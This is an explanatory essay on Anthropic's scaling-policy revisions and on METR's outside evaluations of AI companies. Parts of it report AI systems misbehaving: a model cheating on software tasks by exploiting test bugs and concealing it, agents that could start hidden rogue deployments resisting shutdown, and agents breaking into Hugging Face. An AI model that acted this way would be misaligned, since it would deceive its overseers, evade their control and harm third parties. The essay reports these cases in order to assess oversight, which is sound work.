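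In version 2.0 of its policy (October 2024), Anthropic made autonomous replication a "checkpoint" for further testing instead of an automatic trigger for stronger protections. It added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. It also extended the longest gap between full evaluations from three months to six, because the shorter gap had pushed staff to test often instead of thoroughly. It dropped the fixed sixfold safety margin because it thought the science was too immature to determine how large the margin should be.

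Version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy (March 2025) dropped the promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. Version 2.2, in May, excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. Anthropic argued that a few employees able to steal a model added little risk compared with large numbers of users getting around its safeguards.

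Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company separated what it would do itself from what it recommended for the whole industry. The recommendations still call for a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control, but Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It kept a promise to delay development in only two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one:

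- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed to make a strong case for safety, but only while it believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong case for safety. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good.

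In its 2023 proposal, ARC Evals wanted a developer to stop by default, with an exception if its rivals were dangerous. Anthropic has reversed that default and now promises to stop only if its rivals are behind or careful. Neither promise would apply to a model that could help build bioweapons but could not speed up AI research, though Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its existing safeguards against that danger.

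Anthropic gave three main reasons in its announcement: its thresholds had proved too ambiguous to persuade others that a danger had arrived, Washington had come to favour competitiveness over safety rules, and some of the stronger protections might be impossible for a single company. RAND had written that its highest security level, meant to stop the most capable states, was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the later safety levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but thought this would betray the policy's purpose. It also argued more broadly that if one careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace, though it conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen".

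Anthropic replaced the old promise with a public roadmap of safety goals, which it called nonbinding, and risk reports every three to six months. In the reports, it must disclose when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the danger from other companies' models. If Anthropic relies on that comparison to justify going ahead, it must also describe what it did to seek regulation, and its board must approve the report. The 2023 clause about rivals did not explicitly require Anthropic to admit such risks publicly.

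The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered any such commitment by an AI company worthless. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, had a "rather negative" first reaction in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, but stressed that Anthropic was not lowering any of its existing protections.

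The texts support the critics on the main point. Version 2.2 has a general commitment not to train dangerous models without adequate protections, and version 3.0 does not. This difference doesn't establish whether the change made Anthropic's models more dangerous. Anthropic may be right that it could not have kept the promise, but the promise mattered most in the situation Anthropic cites for withdrawing it, when stopping would be expensive and rivals would not wait.

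The later versions made smaller changes. In April 2026 Anthropic added that it might pause even outside the two situations, and it later let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of its directors, request outside reviews of risk reports. In July, version 3.4 clarified the threshold for automated research, which matters because both promises to delay apply only to models beyond it. If AI makes research much faster but other obstacles keep overall progress steady, that speedup does not put a model over the threshold. A model could still cross it by being able to replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost.

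### The delay of November 2026

Nine months after dropping the general promise, Anthropic paused anyway. It put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay on 30 November in the second part of an essay, and wrote that no incident had prompted it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) includes the key paragraph. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the first part had called for slower AI development.

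The policy then in force does not seem to have required the delay. Amodei described American companies as rarely more than a few months apart, which hardly fits the first promise's condition of a clear lead. In the same paragraph, he did not mention the policy or say that rivals had strong protections. Anthropic had said in April that it was free to pause in other cases if it saw fit, and it most likely did so here.

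So a company can slow down without having promised to, even in a close race. But Anthropic chose what standard to apply, when to start the delay and how long to continue it, and there was no published rule that outsiders could use to predict this. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had raised this problem in September about an earlier slowdown at Anthropic, telling Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

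### From promises to laws

Lawmakers have taken up the idea of published policies more readily than the idea of a pause. METR quotes two examples:

- The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories to define measurable tiers of risk based on what models can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached.
- California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that covers how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, and to comply with it.

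New York's RAISE Act will also require large developers to publish safety frameworks from January 2027, according to the trade publication The Paypers's *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 adds yearly independent audits from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

Under SB 53 a company must follow a framework that it wrote itself, so the company's legal duty is vague if the framework is. Anthropic handles these legal requirements in separate documents, such as its Frontier Compliance Framework, and still calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. When a British official asked Painter in 2025 what a government should do in an emergency, he declined to recommend a measure. He said governments should not rely too heavily on what companies had volunteered, and could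 be tougher on companies than the companies would be on themselves.

Congress was considering a different approach when Chris Painter testified on 30 September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. He told senators it was critical that policymakers have "reliable, factual information" about what AI systems had done (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). His written testimony also covered patterns across the industry and how to anticipate further incidents. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, another group that tests AI models, asked for independent evaluations throughout development (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, favoured making developers pay for the damage their systems cause. This kind of liability doesn't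 require agreed thresholds, but companies pay only after the harm is done, which is of little use against a catastrophe.

Senator Joni Ernst also raised the argument about rivals, saying that China would not pause if the United States did. Senator Ruben Gallego doubted that China's government, which tightly controls the internet, would let AI agents operate unchecked.

### METR's own position

METR proposed these policies, advises companies on writing them, and compares the results. It offers sample drafts and invites developers to ask for help. This work gives METR unusual knowledge of what companies will accept and why they object. But METR also has reasons to be gentle, because a harsh comparison would criticise companies it has advised, and perhaps its own advice. It also relies on many of the same companies for access to their models.

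The problem is smaller because METR takes no money from AI companies and quotes the policies directly, so readers can check its work. It also says that listing a policy is not an endorsement, names the signatories that published nothing, and links to an article by the Federation of American Scientists on the policies' shortcomings. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that critics have attacked some outside evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about AI. Some of METR's early advisers came from that movement, but this is no reason to doubt quotations that anyone can check.

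The lack of grades is a bigger weakness. METR's latest comparison covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, so it lists a promise that Anthropic withdrew eleven weeks later. In a new edition, METR would have to decide whether two narrow promises, both dependent on what rivals do, still count as conditions for halting development. A table that shows only whether a policy contains an element could give version 3.4 the same mark as version 2.2.

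## How METR assesses AI companies from the inside

A company's published policy shows what it has promised, but not what its models can do or how well its staff monitor them. METR needs the company's cooperation to find that out. It had little access at first, but companies have let it see more and more since 2023. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* (2024), METR wrote that its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude should not be considered audits, and described them as informal pilots or research collaborations. Confidentiality agreements covered the work, so METR had no right to tell outsiders what it found. Nobody formally expected the results to affect a release. METR said its priority was to develop the science of evaluations, and that it would be happy for governments or other groups to act as auditors.

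In a January 2025 post, *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, METR argued that testing a model before its release is not an adequate way to manage the risk. A company's staff can use a model long before the public does, and a thief can take the weights as soon as they exist, so a test shortly before release comes too late for either danger.

### Tests before release

METR still does pre-deployment evaluations. In September 2026 it published an evaluation of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026). Anthropic gave METR ten working days of access through an API, which lets outside programs send requests to a model. METR asked whether using Opus 5.5 would now dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already been doing so while Anthropic was developing the model.

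METR set the model five tasks. One was a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Another tested reasoning about concepts. METR drafted a summary, which Anthropic could edit, and then approved the final text for the system card, the document in which a developer describes a new model's abilities and risks.

In its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic concluded that Opus 5.5 was "far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers" and that its internal measures did not show AI doubling the pace of development. It added that external testing was consistent with this. However, METR had said its work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, and the organization had not assessed whether the model was aligned.

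An evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that June shows how hard it has become to measure even a model's capabilities. METR (2026) tried to measure the length of software tasks that the model could complete half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent program, by exploiting bugs in the tests or using forbidden strategies. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours) and 71 hours when it discarded attempts that involved cheating (13 to 11,400 hours). When METR counted cheating as success, the estimate rose above 270 hours, far beyond what its tasks can reliably measure.

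METR considered none of these figures robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the general trend in AI. It judged from these that the model was not far ahead of others and would not fully automate AI research.

METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught the model cheating and concealing things, and had told METR, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. But METR added that it might worry more if a future model misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. METR said that finding out whether a model was behaving better or hiding its misbehaviour would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

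OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve the post. METR said it had changed no conclusions at their request, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In a risk report, a company argues that the danger from its models is low. A reviewer can question that reasoning as well as test a model. METR published its first review of a risk report, Anthropic's, in October 2025. For its March 2026 review of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, METR received an unredacted copy (METR, 2026).

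METR was most critical in May 2026. Anthropic had argued in a report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field. METR replied that the report did not adequately support this. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, but METR thought the sample too small and the questions too coarse. METR's earlier research had shown how difficult it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". It had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

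METR wrote that, based only on the evidence in Anthropic's report, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had emerged since Opus 4.6's release, including METR's own evaluations and the lack of any public report of the model automating a key field. METR published its original review alongside an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's expected changes to the report, so readers can see what METR objected to before the company responded.

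According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's case relied substantially on non-public evidence, such as internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration, but METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

### The Frontier Risk Report

In November 2025 METR announced that it would assess each company as a whole, rather than one model at a time, and combine the results into assessments of the industry. It published the first industry assessment, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to the reasoning those models write before answering. Each also shared non-public information about how its staff used and monitored AI.

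METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without any person's knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence as a detective might:

- means: the harmful actions that the agents were capable of;
- motive: whether they might attempt such actions;
- opportunity: whether an attempt could succeed despite the company's safeguards.

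It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against efforts to find it and shut it down. It expected the robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months.

The companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on METR's earlier agreements. METR wrote a private report for each company, which then decided what non-public information METR could disclose. All four companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

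Any company could also have withdrawn without public disclosure until it approved the use of its information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and left. A company with bad results could easily have kept them out of the report this way. METR admitted that its need for good relations with the companies had influenced its judgement. It challenged redactions only when they seemed important enough, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It stood by its conclusions. One reader of the report commented that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

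### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's closest look at a single company was a study of how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

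Brinsa (2026) adds in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR got more access than it expected, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR worked from records and interviews. It did not ask to try the unreleased models for this assessment, and was not given the chance.

The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose after October 2025 with how fast they had risen since March 2024. It included unreleased models, which it dated by the day most employees got access to them. Bot Mutiny reports that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

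This interval understates the uncertainty in the estimate. As Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. Different assumptions about task difficulty gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later increase look larger than it was.

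When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR said this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports the same lower figure and notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Progress on messier work could be slower.

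METR's overall judgement also relied on evidence it could not publish. Most of the team thought Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but said 1.3 times or three times as fast would not surprise them.

#### How much of the speedup comes from AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. It was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the causes. One researcher said people now tried ideas they would once have skipped because each would have taken a day or two to implement. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

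In informal Slack polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and the company's pace also depends on how long experiments take. AI mostly helped people do research rather than doing it alone. According to Bot Mutiny, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without help, though researchers saw "signs of life".

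METR had little reason to want the higher number. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that improves itself), Mowshowitz (2026) writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. Wishful thinking is therefore an unlikely explanation for the number, but this does not help anyone check the analysis.

#### What Anthropic removed

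Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for its conclusions. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions about risk, disclose the redactions, and say whether its findings depended on them. It also included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

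Bot Mutiny's list of missing evidence includes estimates of progress in algorithms and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but outsiders cannot examine the data behind that finding. METR acknowledged that readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to Brinsa. Anthropic's reason is plausible, and even a reader concerned about safety might not want rivals to learn how to speed up AI research. But Anthropic also has a commercial interest in secrecy, and nobody outside the company and METR can judge whether each redaction was necessary.

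#### A disputed threshold

The factor of two matters because Anthropic's remaining promises to delay development apply only to models that could compress roughly two years of progress into one. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same report. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

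METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher quoted by Mowshowitz, went further, saying that on her reading of the assessment and the policy, Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

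The case for her reading is strong but not conclusive. In its September system card, Anthropic asked whether the pace had doubled because of AI, rather than for any reason. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed in the 1.9 estimate, AI alone would raise the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier rate. That is below two, but the gap is well within the uncertainty. A threshold that depends on such a calculation is a poor trigger for a decision that might cost a company billions.

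### The terms for embedded assessors

While this work was under way, Anthropic announced a lasting arrangement for embedded assessment, in which outside staff work inside a company with access close to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave six METR staff equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto what they publish but can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

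Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. Evaluators can see that material and publish reasoned conclusions. Anthropic wants them to have expertise in testing frontier models and no equity in the company.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. Spreading the work among more groups makes OpenAI less dependent on one group's judgement. Anthropic's offer of nearly the same access as an employee sounds broader than an agreed scope. But as the November assessment showed, each company's right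 to redact matters more than its lack of a veto.

METR also tests how well companies monitor their own AI agents. In March 2026 it reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks probing Anthropic's monitoring and found several new weaknesses. In October it reported similar results from OpenAI, where a METR staff member worked with someone from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its live systems, but Bot Mutiny notes that METR had not verified this.

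### The Hugging Face investigation

In August 2026, METR also published an investigation of the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A month earlier, it had set out the questions that outside investigators should answer after such an incident and the access they might need. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) used the investigation as an example of how to publish evidence. METR explained its methods in an appendix but did not share its prompts or code. Cotra thought a careful reader could interpret the findings about as well as she could.

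She argued that evaluators should concentrate on producing evidence and publishing as much of it as possible, rather than on verifying companies' claims, because most of those claims are still too vague to prove or disprove. Rival companies could then copy protections that work, outside scientists could form their own views, and everyone could tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. The November assessment of Anthropic falls well short of that standard, even though METR had more access than a published report could convey.

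METR cannot force a company to open its records after an accident, so it can investigate using internal evidence only if the company agrees. Companies may have reason to refuse, especially those with the most to hide.

### Work with governments

Governments could change that by making access compulsory. In 2024 METR said its role as an evaluator would depend partly on whether governments did so, and on whether they wanted to work with outside groups or do the audits themselves.

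For now, METR helps governments mainly with methods. It partners with the UK's AI Security Institute and belongs to the AI Safety Institute Consortium under the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It has also commented on the US government's draft guidance, including a 2024 request for fuller advice on capability elicitation. It advises the European AI Office on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI. This work does not give METR an inspector's legal powers.

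### How independent METR is

Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom governments place inside banks and whom the banks cannot remove. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejected the comparison. He argued that METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has.

The assessment that METR published seven weeks later supports his point about authority. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. It did so midway through the assessment, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR could report this but could not make Anthropic complete the check. The team, equivalent to two and a half full-time people, was also small for examining a company of Anthropic's size.

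The charge that METR is too close to AI companies is harder to settle. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at these companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of the companies' staff. Gyges argued that an accountant with comparable ties would have to step aside. People also move between METR and the companies. Barnes came from OpenAI, and Karnofsky, an early adviser, now works at Anthropic. During the Anthropic assessment, one member of METR's team discussed a job with the company, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

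METR refuses AI companies' money, and its policy is to disclose any conflicts of interest it cannot remove. But it admitted in November that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. It must also show companies that it can keep their secrets. In August 2026 it disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to public models and later probed its public systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

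So far METR has been willing to publicly criticize Anthropic, the company that gives it the most access. In May it called Anthropic's case on automated research inadequate, and in November it disputed the company's public account of its own speed. An evaluator that had lost its independence would be unlikely to do either. But the Frontier Risk Report shows that METR sometimes withholds criticisms from the public.
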